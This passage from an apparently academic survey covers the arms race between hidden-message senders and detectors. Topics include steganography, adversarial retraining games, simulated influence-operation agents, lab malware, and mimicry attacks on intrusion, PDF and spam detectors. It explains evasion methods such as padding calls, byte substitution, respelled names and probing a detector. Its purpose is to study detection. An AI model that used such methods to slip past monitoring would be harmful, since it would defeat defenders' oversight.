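The rounds reduced the sender's safe payload by very different amounts. MOD lost nearly all of it, since even 0.10 was no longer safe. HUGO and the generated pictures lost none to the specific new features once the sender had made the repair. The loss depended on how much of the sender's advantage came from the gap in the features. MOD had looked good because its changes lay outside the detector's features, so closing the gap removed its advantage. HUGO's edge at 90 and the generated pictures' fixed norm were accidents of construction that the sender could correct without moving the message.

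In ordinary photographs, though, the amount a sender can hide without being detected has fallen over the long run. A sender who once filled the last bit of every pixel now has to stay at a fraction of a bit per pixel, because detectors have kept their older measurements and added new ones. Detectors' gains have become smaller where they matter most to a careful sender, as the modest fall in the reactive payload suggests. These results don't suggest that the payload will fall to zero. Parts of a photograph are as irregular as the sender's changes, and there a detector can tell the two apart only as far as it can predict the noise.

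Generated images gave senders a new place to hide messages, but the payload there is not obviously larger. The seed of a standard 512 by 512 pixel image holds 16,384 bits, or about 0.06 bits per pixel before error correction. That is less than a third of the 0.191 bits per pixel at which the network of Kaziakhmedov and colleagues begins, on average, to react to S-UNIWARD. The two figures come from different tests, and a network that does not react to one image might still detect a signal across a hundred. Within a single image, though, the move did not restore the capacity that senders had lost in photographs. Its advantages are that the message can survive JPEG compression and that, after the repair, a hundred images gave this detector no more evidence than one. However, a sender can use generated images only where other people post enough of them to make them look innocent.

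## What happens when detector and sender train in turn

In image steganography, each round of the contest took months or years because people had to invent the next hiding scheme or set of features. Two learning programs can go through these rounds much faster, with the sender training against the current detector and the detector then training against the new sender. Such experiments usually fix in advance what the sender may change and what raw data the detector sees, so they mainly test whether repeated retraining gradually defeats the sender, leads to a stable balance, or makes the two cycle through the same strategies.

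### Convergence, cycles and forgetting

A best response is the strategy that does best against the opponent's current strategy. In the simplest form of alternating training, the sender plays its best response to the current detector, the detector plays its best response to the new sender, and so on. If each side has finitely many strategies and always answers a given strategy in the same way, the two must eventually return to a combination they have already played and repeat the same sequence from then on.

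If the repeated stretch is a single combination, training has converged. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This happens, for instance, if one filter is the best response to every kind of spam. Otherwise, the two sides cycle through several combinations. They can't make progress forever in such a game, because that would require an endless supply of new strategies.

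A cycle often continues because the detector forgets, meaning that it loses the ability to catch an old strategy while learning to catch a new one. Suppose a filter trains only on last month's spam. While all the spam is plain text, the filter learns which words are suspicious. The spammers then put their advertisements in attached pictures, and a filter retrained only on picture spam may stop recognizing those words. Text spam then gets through again, so the spammers return to it. The blind region has not grown, because the filter still receives the text and a better decision rule could use it.

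Learning programs only approximate best responses. Hill (2025) notes in *Co-Evolving Complexity* that each learner's environment changes whenever another learner adapts, which makes training unstable. Hill's experiment with a grid game, in which an attacker sends units against four defenders, suggests why researchers accept this instability. The attacker attacked from both sides at once in 94% of games after training against defenders that were also learning, but in only 13.7% after training against defenders that moved at random. Likewise, a sender that never meets a competent detector is under little pressure to learn evasion, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what the detector will face later.

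### Five rounds between an embedder and a network

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, ran five rounds between a JPEG hiding scheme and a neural network detector. The scheme starts from the costs that J-UNIWARD assigns to changing each coefficient. The sender uses a copy of the network to calculate whether raising or lowering each coefficient would make the network more likely to classify the image as having no hidden message. It then halves the cost of a change in that direction and doubles the cost of the opposite change.

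Tilting the costs this way makes the sender change more coefficients, so the sender tilts as few costs as possible. It first embeds the whole message without tilting any. If the network flags the result, the sender tries again with tilted costs for a tenth of the coefficients, then two tenths, and so on until the network no longer flags the picture. The receiver reads the message in the usual way.

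The experiment used 500,000 photographs, and the payload in the five-round game was 0.4 bits per non-zero AC coefficient. In each round, the sender attacked a network that had trained on the previous round's scheme. A second network then trained on the new scheme.

| Round | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining | Gap in points | Average error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
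| 1 | 99.6% | 24.2% | 75.4 | 25.8% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 26.2% | 72.1 | 26.3% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 26.1% | 71.5 | 25.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 23.8% | 74.5 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 22.9% | 76.1 | 23.2% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that whoever moves last, knowing the opponent's latest move, has a great advantage. The gap in missed pictures stayed between 71 and 76 points throughout.

This gap measures the advantage of moving last, but it doesn't show which side gains over the rounds. The average error after retraining is a better measure of that. It fell from 25.8% to 23.2%, a small gain for the detector, but five rounds of a single experiment cannot show whether the fall would continue. The same kind of network had an average error of 18.7% on plain J-UNIWARD, so even a fully informed detector did worse against the adaptive sender than against one that did not adapt. In the first round, adapting let the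 sender hide about 0.1 more bits per coefficient without being easier to detect, because the adaptive scheme at a payload of 0.4 was about as hard to detect as plain J-UNIWARD at 0.3.

The sender had not found the blind region, even though the network missed 99.6% of the pictures carrying messages. It flagged only 0.4% of these but 17.5% of innocent pictures, because the sender had overdone its disguise and made its pictures look less suspicious than innocent ones. Reversing the network's classifications would have cut the average error from 58.5% to 41.5%. Retraining reduced the error much further, so by the test in the first section this was imperfect mimicry.

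Disguising messages too heavily can also leave the sender no better off once the detector is retrained. When Tang and colleagues made the sender tilt half of the costs in every picture, the old network still missed 96.2% of the messages, but the retrained network's average error was 18.7%, the same as for plain embedding. Tilting 30% of the costs at the same places in every picture lowered the retrained network's error to 14.6%. As with MOD, fitting the scheme closely to one detector made it easier for the next detector to find.

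### What a retrained detector forgets

In each round, Tang's network trained only on the newest scheme, and the published results do not show how well it still recognised the older ones. Shi, Tondi and colleagues measured this in a similar game in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019). They applied the same method to S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel, using 10,000 photographs, and let the sender choose what share of the pixels to give tilted costs. The sender always tilted the costs against the original network. The detector's owner had to guess the sender's share and train a new network on it. Shi and colleagues trained a network for each of 21 shares, from 0% to 100%, and tested every network against every share.

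The original network missed 24.0% of plain S-UNIWARD messages, but 91.7% when the sender tilted 10% of the costs. A network trained on that 10% setting missed only 36.1% of those messages, but 96.8% of the plain ones. It could no longer tell pictures with plain messages from innocent ones, since it flagged 3.2% of the former and about 4.1% of the latter, so a higher threshold for raising an alarm does not explain the misses. The traces that the original network had used were still in the pixels.

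The following table gives the average error, in percent, for three of the networks and three of the sender's settings.

| Network trained on | Plain embedding | 10% tilted | 75% tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding | 20.9 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| 5% tilted | 26.3 | 27.1 | 37.8 |
| 10% tilted | 50.5 | 20.1 | 2.1 |

If the sender and the detector's owner have only these options and take turns choosing their best response, their choices cycle. Against the original network, the sender does best by tilting 75% of the costs, which raises the error to 58.7%. The owner responds with the network trained at 10%, and the error drops to 2.1%. But this network no longer detects plain embedding, so the sender goes back to plain embedding and the error rises to 50.5%. The owner then does best by returning to the original network, and the cycle begins again.

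Alternating training never uses the network trained at 5%, because that network is not the best against any of the three settings. Yet it is the only one that does tolerably well against all three, with a worst error of 37.8%. Each of the other two does no better than guessing against one of the settings.

### Why an archive helps

A detector can find such compromises by responding to everything the sender has done so far, not just its latest move. In fictitious play, each side plays the best response to the opponent's past strategies, weighted by how often each occurred. Either side may keep switching forever, but if the game is finite and zero-sum (one side's gain is always the other's loss), the shares of time each side spends on its strategies converge to an equilibrium. This is a classical result of game theory, although convergence can take a great many rounds.

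The equilibrium may be a mixture, in which each side chooses among its strategies at random with fixed probabilities. At equilibrium in the table's game, the detector's owner uses the network trained at 5% about 81% of the time and the one trained at 10% the rest of the time. The sender embeds plainly about 60% of the time and tilts 75% of the costs the rest of the time. The average error is then about 31%. The detector's owner can hold it to that level even if the sender knows the proportions, as long as the sender doesn't know which network will examine the next picture. In this game, random choice removes the advantage of moving last that Tang and colleagues observed.

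The game is not zero-sum, because the sender wants to maximise missed messages while the detector's owner also cares about false alarms. Shi and colleagues show that it still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game over the average error. The sender cannot affect the false-alarm rate, which depends only on which network the owner chose, so adding that rate to the sender's score does not change the sender's best setting.

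Double oracle is a second procedure with an archive. Each side begins with a short list of strategies. In each round, one solves the game restricted to those lists, then finds each side's best response to the opponent's current mixture, chosen from all its strategies, and adds it to that side's list. Suppose that in the table's game the sender starts with plain embedding and the detector's owner with the original network, which gives an error of 20.9%. The sender adds the 75% setting, and the error rises to 58.7%. The detector's owner then adds the network trained at 10%, and the best mixtures give 33.9%. Against these mixtures, the detector's best response is the network trained at 5%, and the sender's is the 10% setting. Once both are on the lists, the error is about 31% and neither side can improve on it.

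The procedure must stop because there are finitely many strategies and every round before the last adds at least one to the lists. When it stops, neither side can do better by switching to a strategy outside the lists, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game.

The guarantee is useful, but it assumes that each side can find its exact best response, and training a network gives only an approximation. The limit it puts on the detector's error can also be high. If one of the sender's strategies lies in the blind region, the sender can play it every time and keep the detector's error close to that of guessing. An archive can't help with that, because it improves only the decision rule.

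The equilibrium also depends on each side's options. Shi and colleagues trained further networks at finer settings. If the detector chooses between the networks trained at 5% and 6% with equal probability, its average error is at most about 29% against every setting in their finer table, compared with the 31% above. A new option for the sender, by contrast, can only raise the equilibrium error or leave it unchanged.

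Shi and colleagues also trained a single network on both kinds of example, rather than choosing between two specialised networks. They mixed the settings in the proportions that their equilibrium prescribed, and report that this improved detection. They point out that the comparison favours the detector, because the sender kept playing the old equilibrium and did not adapt to the new network.

### Simulated influence operators

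Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, used an archive of opponents in a setting closer to real life. They started from 20 influence campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments and removed, with releases dated from October 2018 to February 2021. They used twelve for training and eight for testing. Ordinary accounts with similar topics and levels of activity served as innocent cases.

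The simulated operators, which Tian and Rizoiu call agents, first learned to imitate accounts from the twelve training campaigns. Before each post, an agent chooses one of 28 emotion labels, decides whether to write or retweet, and picks a delay between ten seconds and a day. A language model that stays fixed during training then writes the text. The detector reads the account's posts in order and decides after each one whether to wait, flag the account or clear it. Training penalizes a miss twice as much as a false alarm, and also slightly penalizes waiting.

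Agents and detectors trained in turn in nine games, one for each combination of three kinds of agent and three goals. At the start, one kind of agent only imitated real accounts, another had also learned to attract reactions, and the third had practised evading a separate detector. The goal was to evade detection, attract reactions or do both. In a tenth game, the agent kept imitating real accounts and only the detector learned. To limit forgetting, Tian and Rizoiu stored every earlier version of the detector and every batch of the agents' posts, and sometimes trained each side against a randomly chosen old opponent, which is close to fictitious play.

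They then tested each game's agents against the detectors from all ten games and ranked the agents by how often they escaped. A new detector trained on all the agents, starting with the easiest and adding harder ones as it improved. At each stage it practised most on the ones it missed most often.

The table compares this detector with three others. The last column comes from a second test, in which Tian and Rizoiu froze each detector and trained new agents to evade it.

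| Detector trained on | Agents missed | False alarms | Worst miss rate against new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Agents that had practised evasion | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Whole population, random order | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Whole population, easiest first | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The fall in the share of agents missed, from 0.43 to 0.15, somewhat overstates the improvement, because the test used new posts from the same agents that the best detector had trained on. The attack by new agents is a stronger test. New agents needed as few as 14 training steps to get more than half of their attempts past the static detector, which had trained only on archived campaigns. None of them managed this against the best detector within the 100 steps they were allowed.

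The detector in the second row trained only against agents that had practised evasion, and it specialised in them. Among new agents, it missed 31% of those that had practised evasion, 41% of those that had learned to attract reactions and 64% of those that started as plain imitations. The detectors that trained on the whole population had no comparable weakness. Even in random order, training on a varied population cut the worst miss rate from 81% to 37%, so variety accounts for most of the gain and the order of training for the rest.

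These results are compatible with the near-total evasion that Tang and colleagues observed in every round, because Tang's sender had a copy of the network and could calculate which changes would fool it. Tian and Rizoiu's agents saw only whether the detector kept watching, and had to learn by trial and error. The new agents that started as plain imitations also had to stay close to the behaviour they had copied. In a separate check on the original agents, removing this requirement let them evade detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often. A better-informed or less constrained operator might therefore push the miss rate well above 0.23.

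### Seeking an audience

Real influence operators want to reach people as well as avoid detection, and the two goals can conflict. Agents trained only to attract reactions tended to become easier to catch. In the clearest example, an agent learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, while the plain imitations waited about ten minutes and shared much less emotional content. Fast, emotional retweeting was also typical of the archived campaigns, so the static detector had already learned to flag it. During this training, that detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

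Tian and Rizoiu also measured how many accounts survived without being flagged by the static detector. Among agents that sought only reactions, survival was 11 points lower than for plain imitations if the agents started as imitations, and 5 points lower if they had practised evasion. It was 2 points higher if they had already learned to attract reactions, and this group gained by far the most reactions. A model predicted all the reactions, since no real audience saw the posts.

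Agents that sought both to evade detection and to draw reactions could often achieve much of each. When agents sought only to evade, those that had practised evasion had a survival rate 32 points higher than plain imitations. When they also sought reactions, it was 29 points higher. For the other two kinds of agent, adding the second goal lowered survival by 12 points. Seeking reactions therefore made survival harder but did not force the agents to reveal themselves, so fast, emotional retweeting is not a conserved feature.

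### Real campaigns over several years

Tian and Rizoiu used eight held-out campaigns to test whether training against simulated evaders helps with real accounts. They scored detectors with macro F1, which combines the share of accounts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over operators and ordinary users. On these balanced tests, a perfect score is 1 and chance is roughly 0.5. On campaigns by governments absent from the training data, the best detector scored 0.81 and the static one 0.62.

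IOHunter, an existing detector that had not trained against evaders, scored 0.79, and its difference from 0.81 is within the variation between training runs. IOHunter also looks at relations between accounts, while Tian and Rizoiu's detector judges each account by its own history. On unfamiliar real campaigns, then, measuring these relations helped about as much as training against a population of evaders. IOHunter did clearly worse against the simulated agents, scoring 0.63 against 0.83 on those that started as imitations, but the other detector had already faced these agents.

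The benefit also varied between campaigns. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the static detector caught 90% of the accounts in the 2018 archive of Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the best detector caught 94%. For a group of accounts linked to the GRU, Russian military intelligence, the figures were 42% and 73%. Only 14% of the GRU accounts' tweets were retweets, and the accounts posted mostly through Twitter's website rather than scheduling software. The simulated agents that evaded best had also learned to post more slowly and retweet less. This similarity may explain why training on those agents helped detect the GRU accounts, although nothing suggests that the GRU accounts were trying to evade this kind of detector.

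Detectors also did worse without recent training data. After training on campaigns from 2018 to 2020, the static detector scored 0.74 on campaigns from 2021, but it scored only 0.55 when the 2020 data was left out. Leaving out that data lowered the best detector's score from 0.86 to 0.79, so training on varied opponents made the year's gap less damaging, though recent examples still helped.

These archives contain only operations that Twitter found. A campaign that moved its signal somewhere Twitter did not look would be missing from them, so we cannot use them to measure how often that happens.

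### What the simulated agents could not do

The agents could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts. The detector had access to the text and timing of every post and to whether it was a retweet, so each of these choices affected something it could observe. An agent could not put its message in a picture, take over an established account, coordinate with other accounts or move to a different platform. It could imitate ordinary users more closely, but it could not move its signal to something the detector did not record. The study therefore tests learning within a fixed set of moves, where the guarantees for finite games have some bearing, and provides no evidence about what happens when the sender can add new moves.

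*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives one example of a sender whose set of moves did grow. Luo built both sides of the contest. Variants of a self-adapting malicious program ran on an isolated network of virtual machines, where the defence could find and shut them down. Luo's behavioural detector caught the original program 93% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.84%.

In the first generation, the defence relied on blacklists and raised no alerts in any of 12 test conditions. All the variants survived equally well, so there was no basis for selecting among them. In the second, the defence actively hunted the variants and eliminated all nine. An attempt to push one setting further then failed because of fixed limits elsewhere in the program, and the defence eliminated the variants faster than before. For the fourth generation, Luo let two previously fixed settings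 vary. One variant then survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and went undetected through six rounds of hunting. It escaped by combining two methods that Luo's analysis of the detector had already predicted.

The successful variant appeared only after Luo gave the sender more freedom. The earlier variants failed because they were limited in what they could change, so their failure does not prove that the detector would catch every version of the program. Luo still argues that defenders have the long-run advantage if they concentrate on stopping such programs from spreading, and notes that nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding on a large scale outside the laboratory. Three runs of one successful variant are too few to show how reliably it escapes, and because the contest ended with the sender's first success, it does not show whether the defence would have recovered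 in the next round.

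## What it costs a sender to move its signal

Luo's malicious program escaped after Luo let two more of its settings vary, and it is tempting to conclude that a sender with enough freedom can always move out of a detector's sight. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The sender's behaviour has some property that the detector does not measure.
2. The sender can find out what it is.
3. The signal still does its job there.
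4. If there is a receiver, the receiver can follow.

If all four held after every feature expansion, V would never reach zero. But each can fail, and a sender that can move its signal may still lose more than it gains by doing so.

### Hiding places that are worth little

The safest of the premises is that an unmeasured property exists. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives examples for detectors that record only a program's system calls, as stide does. On some old versions of the Solaris operating system, an intruder could gain full control by triggering the routine that handles division by zero, which involves no system call. A hijacked web browser could silently drop every headline about one political party. A hijacked mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive.

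A record of system calls shows none of this. But Wagner and Soto judge that an intruder can do only limited harm to the rest of the machine without system calls, because a program needs them to write files or open connections. The intruder can avoid detection this way, but V is small. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether the signal still works after the move.

### Finding what an attack cannot do without

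In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of malicious PDF files that an attacker cannot change. A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages and scripts, and the route from the root to an object is its structural path. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when somebody opens the file. One detector they studied, SL2013, records which of 6,087 common paths a file contains.

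Researchers took working malicious files, deleted the objects at one path at a time, and opened each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does. If the malicious behaviour continued, the attack did not need that path. For the remaining paths, they replaced the object with one from a harmless file and tested again. Results sometimes differed between files, so they dropped a path if the number of files that did not need it was at least three times the number that did. Eight of the 6,087 paths remained.

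Four of the eight conserved features involve JavaScript. Another is /Pages, which ordinary documents also need, so a feature can be conserved without helping to identify malicious files. Useful features are also often not conserved. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose the eight paths that best separated malicious from harmless files, only three were conserved. Many strong statistical clues, such as whether the file names an author, come from carelessness that attackers can easily correct.

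The test of conserved features used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. EvadeML keeps the variants that look most harmless to the detector but still act maliciously in the sandbox, then alters those again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants each. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that the detector still caught. Hidost is a later version of SL2013 that merges similar paths into 961 features.

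| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on simulated attacks that can change any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained on simulated attacks that cannot change conserved features | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own output | 96% | 98% |

The simulated attacks change the list of features directly, whether or not a working file could have those features. An unrestricted attack can therefore get past the detector by removing the script, which leaves a harmless file. Training the detector to label such examples malicious probably wastes much of the training and teaches it to flag harmless files.

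Retraining on EvadeML's output looks best for SL2013, but that result didn't hold for other attacks. Most detectors retrained this way caught none of the files produced by MalGAN, which only adds features to a malicious file, while detectors retrained with the conserved features held fixed caught all of them.

### When the conserved feature fails

A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved paths caught every EvadeML variant, but discarding the other 6,079 paths made it much worse at classifying ordinary files. Flagging every file that contains JavaScript gives a false alarm on 4% of harmless files and misses 14% of malicious ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the eight paths together miss 11%.

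The missed 14% are attacks that use something other than JavaScript. JavaScript is therefore conserved within attacks that rely on it, but an attacker who wants to infect a computer through a PDF can choose another kind of attack. Deleting one object at a time cannot reveal an alternative that requires several changes at once.

A detector can also fail to measure something the attacker has to keep. The PDF format lets a writer spell names in numerical codes, so /JS can become /#4a#53. PDFRate, a third detector, counts keywords in a file, and the implementation that Tong and colleagues tested did not recognise the coded spelling. When they respelled seven names this way, a detector that used only PDFRate's four conserved features caught none of the attacks, although the scripts still ran. Decoding the names before counting them would defeat this trick, but the same failure can occur wherever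 a detector measures only the usual form of something.

The full version of PDFRate, retrained on simulated attacks that held the conserved features fixed, still caught 98% of the respelled files. Knowing which four features the attacker must keep had improved its training, but the detector also relied on others.

### Swapping one feature for another

Spammers often don't need any particular word. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik study senders who replace an observed feature with an equivalent, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance". Similarly, an intruder on a Unix system can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat".

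Earlier models of evasion charged the sender for each feature it changed. In the version from Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, the cost is

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where x lists the features of the email that the spammer would ideally send, x′ those of the email it does send, and aᵢ the cost of changing feature i by one. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features record which words are present, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, for one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik group equivalent words into classes and charge nothing for a swap within a class.

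Swapping words can let a spammer evade a filter when it is unwilling to delete every word the filter penalises. Suppose a filter penalises six words in an advertisement, and the spammer will delete at most five. It won't delete all six, so it sends the original and the filter catches it. If two of the words have equivalents that the filter ignores, and swaps don't count toward the limit, the spammer can swap those two and delete the other four.

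Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of filter on Enron emails. They ranked 3,000 features by how much their frequency differed between spam and ordinary mail, and gave the filters between 5 and 1,000 of the highest-ranked ones. Without evasion, error usually stopped falling beyond a certain number of features. When a simulated spammer tried to evade the filters, the best number of features was generally higher. Ordinary feature selection may drop a rarely used synonym because it adds little to detection while nobody is avoiding the common word. A spammer can then substitute the synonym, which the filter doesn't include among its features.

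A small feature set is dangerous when the sender can use the omitted features just as well as the included ones. The eight paths that withstood EvadeML are consistent with this, since Tong and colleagues chose them because the attack depended on them. The eight paths chosen by their statistical value did badly.

One remedy is to replace each group of equivalents with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. This often worked well on the Enron emails but relatively poorly on another collection. It also requires the defender to know the equivalents in advance. A second method is to choose the filter by anticipating the spammer's best reply. The resulting filters used more features when the spammer was allowed more attempts.

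### Matching more statistics at once

A sender who stays within the measured features has to make them all look innocent at once. Wagner and Soto describe this as a search for an overlap between two sets of system call traces: A, those the detector accepts, and M, those that achieve the intruder's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when some trace belongs to both. A detector with a window of six checks each call against only the previous five, so a program can represent A as a finite set of states with permitted steps between them. If M has a similar description, the program can search the overlap completely, which took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's tests.

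M is large because an intruder can pad an attack with almost any system call. For example, asking to open a nonexistent file has no effect, but the detector records the call and ignores its failure.

Wagner and Soto applied this to a published attack on wuftpd, a file server, and to pH, a descendant of stide. The attack opened a command shell with full control of the machine. Their first search found no overlap, however much padding it allowed, because the normal record offered no way to reach three of the attack's calls. They then changed the attack to add a new administrator's account to the password file instead of opening a shell. The second search found a trace of about 135 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. They confirmed that stide would accept the trace without any mismatches, but did not run it as a live attack.

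The detector had therefore ruled out one way of causing harm but not another. The intruder had to add about 16 padding calls for each useful one and give up immediate control, though the new account might allow a login later. Wagner and Soto recommend that detectors record the arguments of calls and whether calls fail, which would expose much of the padding.

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, work out the price of padding for PAYL, a detector that measures how often each byte value occurs in packets of network traffic. Their attack replaces each byte of the malicious code with one that is common in normal traffic, using a substitution table, and then adds padding. Suppose that after the substitution one byte value makes up 12% of the attack but only 4% of normal traffic. Padding can dilute it but not remove it, so the padded attack must be at least three times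 as long. In general, the smallest possible ratio of padded to unpadded length is

δ = max (f̂ᵢ / fᵢ),

where f̂ᵢ is the share of byte value i in the substituted attack and fᵢ its share in normal traffic. At that length, the sender can match every byte frequency exactly.

A second version of PAYL counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. There are 256 byte values but 65,536 pairs, and a substitution that matches the normal frequencies of single bytes can easily produce pairs that never occur in normal traffic. Fogla and colleagues prove that finding a one-for-one substitution that uses only permitted pairs is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The sender can avoid forbidden pairs by using several bytes to encode each byte of the attack, but this makes the attack much longer. Each new statistic further constrains the sender's choices, so the sender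 has to accept a longer attack or a worse match.

In practice, counting byte pairs made the detector only slightly harder to evade. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and with 730-byte packets, an attack using a separate substitution table for each packet needed two packets to get past the single-byte version and three to get past the pair version. A quick approximate method was enough to find the substitutions. Byte pairs also vary a lot between innocent packets, so the detector had to tolerate large deviations to avoid false alarms. A sender only has to come as close to normal as innocent traffic does, whereas the proof concerns perfect matches in the hardest cases.

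### Bringing the receiver along

A spy who moves a message has to tell the receiver where to find it, which an intruder doesn't have to do because an attack can work without anyone reading it. If the message could be in any of a thousand equally good places, the receiver needs about ten bits of information to identify the right one.

The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a list of fallback places for the signal. This works until the defender has closed every place on the list, and a defender who captures either party's copy learns all of them. The sender and receiver can also lose contact if the sender believes a place is no longer safe and the receiver does not.

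A shared key is more flexible. It is a secret number that both parties' programs use to work out where the message goes, for example in which pixels of a photograph. The defender may know exactly how the program works without knowing the key. But whatever the key, the message can only go in places that the program already supports. If a new feature exposes all of those places, the two parties need a new program, and the defender may notice the sender passing it to the receiver.

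Without any agreement, they can try to guess the same place. Game theorists call a choice that stands out to both sides a focal point. Suppose the sender picks place i with probability qᵢ and the receiver, who reasons in the same way, independently does likewise. They meet with probability Σqᵢ². A defender who shares their background and watches only the likeliest place finds the sender with probability max qᵢ, which is never smaller. If there are three places with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the receiver finds the message 38% of the time and the defender 50%. The receiver can draw level by always checking the likeliest place, but can only do better by knowing something that the defender doesn't, such as a shared past. (This assumes that the defender can recognise the signal once it looks in the right place.)

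Spammers rely on such a convention when they write "claerance", because readers of English can work out what it means. The filter's designers can work it out too, so they can group such spellings together.

A message can also carry its own decoding instructions. The attacks of Fogla and colleagues have to do this because the target computer has no prearranged way to decode them when they arrive. Each attack includes a decoding program and the substitution table. Their malicious code contained 109 different byte values, so a single table for all of it takes at least 109 bytes, about a quarter of the smallest packet they used. The sender cannot encode the program and table in the same way as the rest, so they disturb the statistics that the padding is meant to correct, and the sender has to adjust the substitution to account for them.

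### Secret features and what probing reveals

If the features are public, a sender can search for the blind region offline, with no risk during the search, as Wagner and Soto did. Keeping the features secret would prevent this, but Wagner and Soto doubt that the design of a widely used detector can be kept secret. They expect the record of normal behavior to be only slightly easier to protect, because the same software behaves similarly on other machines. Fogla and colleagues' attacker watched ordinary traffic to the target and needed only 8 to 40 packets of a given length to learn a usable profile.

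A randomly chosen setting is easier to keep secret than a whole design. Fogla and colleagues suggest counting pairs of bytes that lie a secret distance apart, and combining several such counts. Kayacık and colleagues describe a version of pH that compares the calls at nine randomly placed positions within a window of twenty. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine positions out of twenty, so a sender with a copy of the program from another machine would not know which positions it uses on this one.

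However, the sender may not need to know the setting if it can test the detector. Lowd and Meek dropped the usual assumption that an attacker knows the detector perfectly and studied how an attacker could reverse engineer it. Suppose a filter blocks one email and passes another, and the two differ in 1,000 words. The spammer can build a chain of emails that changes the first into the second one word at a time. The spammer tests the email in the middle of the chain, then keeps halving whichever part still has different verdicts at its ends. This takes only ten tests to find a single word that changes the verdict.

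EvadeML likewise used only the scores that SL2013 and Hidost returned. Kayacık and colleagues evolved attacks using only a detector's outputs, such as its anomaly rates, and found these attacks as effective as those designed with inside knowledge of the detector. pH's defensive response also provides feedback. It delays a suspicious program, doubling the delay with each recent mismatch, so an intruder can estimate its score by timing its own calls.

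Not every sender gets so many attempts. Li and Vorobeychik point out that a spammer has to send a real batch of emails to run a test, and they allowed their simulated spammers only five or ten tests in the main comparisons. Tests also give the defender new examples. A detector that records everything and reacts only later gives the sender nothing to learn from in the meantime, but it lets some harm happen first. Even if a signal passes a test, a feature added later may still find it in archived data.

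### Putting a price on distortion

In the cases so far, senders that moved their signals had to use longer attacks, abandon goals or make room for decoding tables. Moving a signal can also reduce the sender's audience, as it did for the operators that Tian and Rizoiu simulated, or its range, as it does for bats that call quietly so that moths do not hear them.

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, represent such costs by a single penalty. In their model, normal users send messages with distribution f₀ and abnormal users send messages with distribution f₁. The detector flags the set of messages that gives the highest detection rate while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a limit α. An attacker between the users and the detector can change the abnormal users' messages so that they follow a new distribution σ. It chooses σ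 to minimise

detection rate + λ ∫ σ ln(σ / f₁).

The integral is the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original. It is zero if the attacker changes nothing and grows as the messages become less like those that the abnormal users would have sent. The number λ is the price of distortion. (A similar term applies to normal users' messages, which the attacker leaves alone.)

Suppose first that the detector does not know about the attacker and keeps its old rule. The attacker's best choice is then to multiply the probability of every flagged message by e^(−1/λ) and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. If the detection rate without an attacker was p, it becomes

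p e^(−1/λ) / (p e^(−1/λ) + 1 − p).

With p at 90%, the detection rate is 89% when the penalty λ is 10, 77% when it is 1, 55% when it is 0.5 and 6% when it is 0.2. Detection returns to its ordinary level as the penalty grows and falls to zero as the penalty vanishes.

A detector that expects the attacker does better than this, but worse than it would with no attacker. Its detection rate doesn't have to fall to zero, because it could flag a share α of all messages at random and catch the same share of abnormal users.

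Relative entropy is convenient, but it measures how much the messages change, not how much the change hinders the sender. The 127 padding calls in Wagner and Soto's attack distort the messages a lot but barely hinder the intruder, while removing one script from a malicious PDF distorts it only slightly but ruins the attack. Tong and colleagues make the same objection to simple distance measures. A realistic model would need a separate penalty for each kind of change.

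The formula does allow for conserved features, however. If p is exactly 1, the detection rate stays at 1 for every λ above zero. The detector then flags everything that an abnormal user could originally have sent, and the relative-entropy penalty for sending anything else is infinite. In this model, a low penalty on distortion lets a sender defeat an unaware detector only if some of the original messages already got through.

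### When a sender cannot move

In Wagner and Soto's terms, a sender has no worthwhile way to evade detection if A (the traces the detector accepts) and M (the traces that achieve the sender's goal) do not overlap, or if using any trace in the overlap would lose the sender more than it gains. This test is reliable only if M includes every way of reaching the goal. Their first search found no overlap only because M was limited to variants of one attack, and a defender can seldom list all the alternatives.

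Pinning is most likely when a sender can't achieve its goal without doing something observable that is rare in innocent behaviour. The detector must also recognise this behaviour in every form it can take, including unusual spellings and uncommon locations. If both conditions hold, the defender can publish the detector, because knowing how it works doesn't help the sender evade it.

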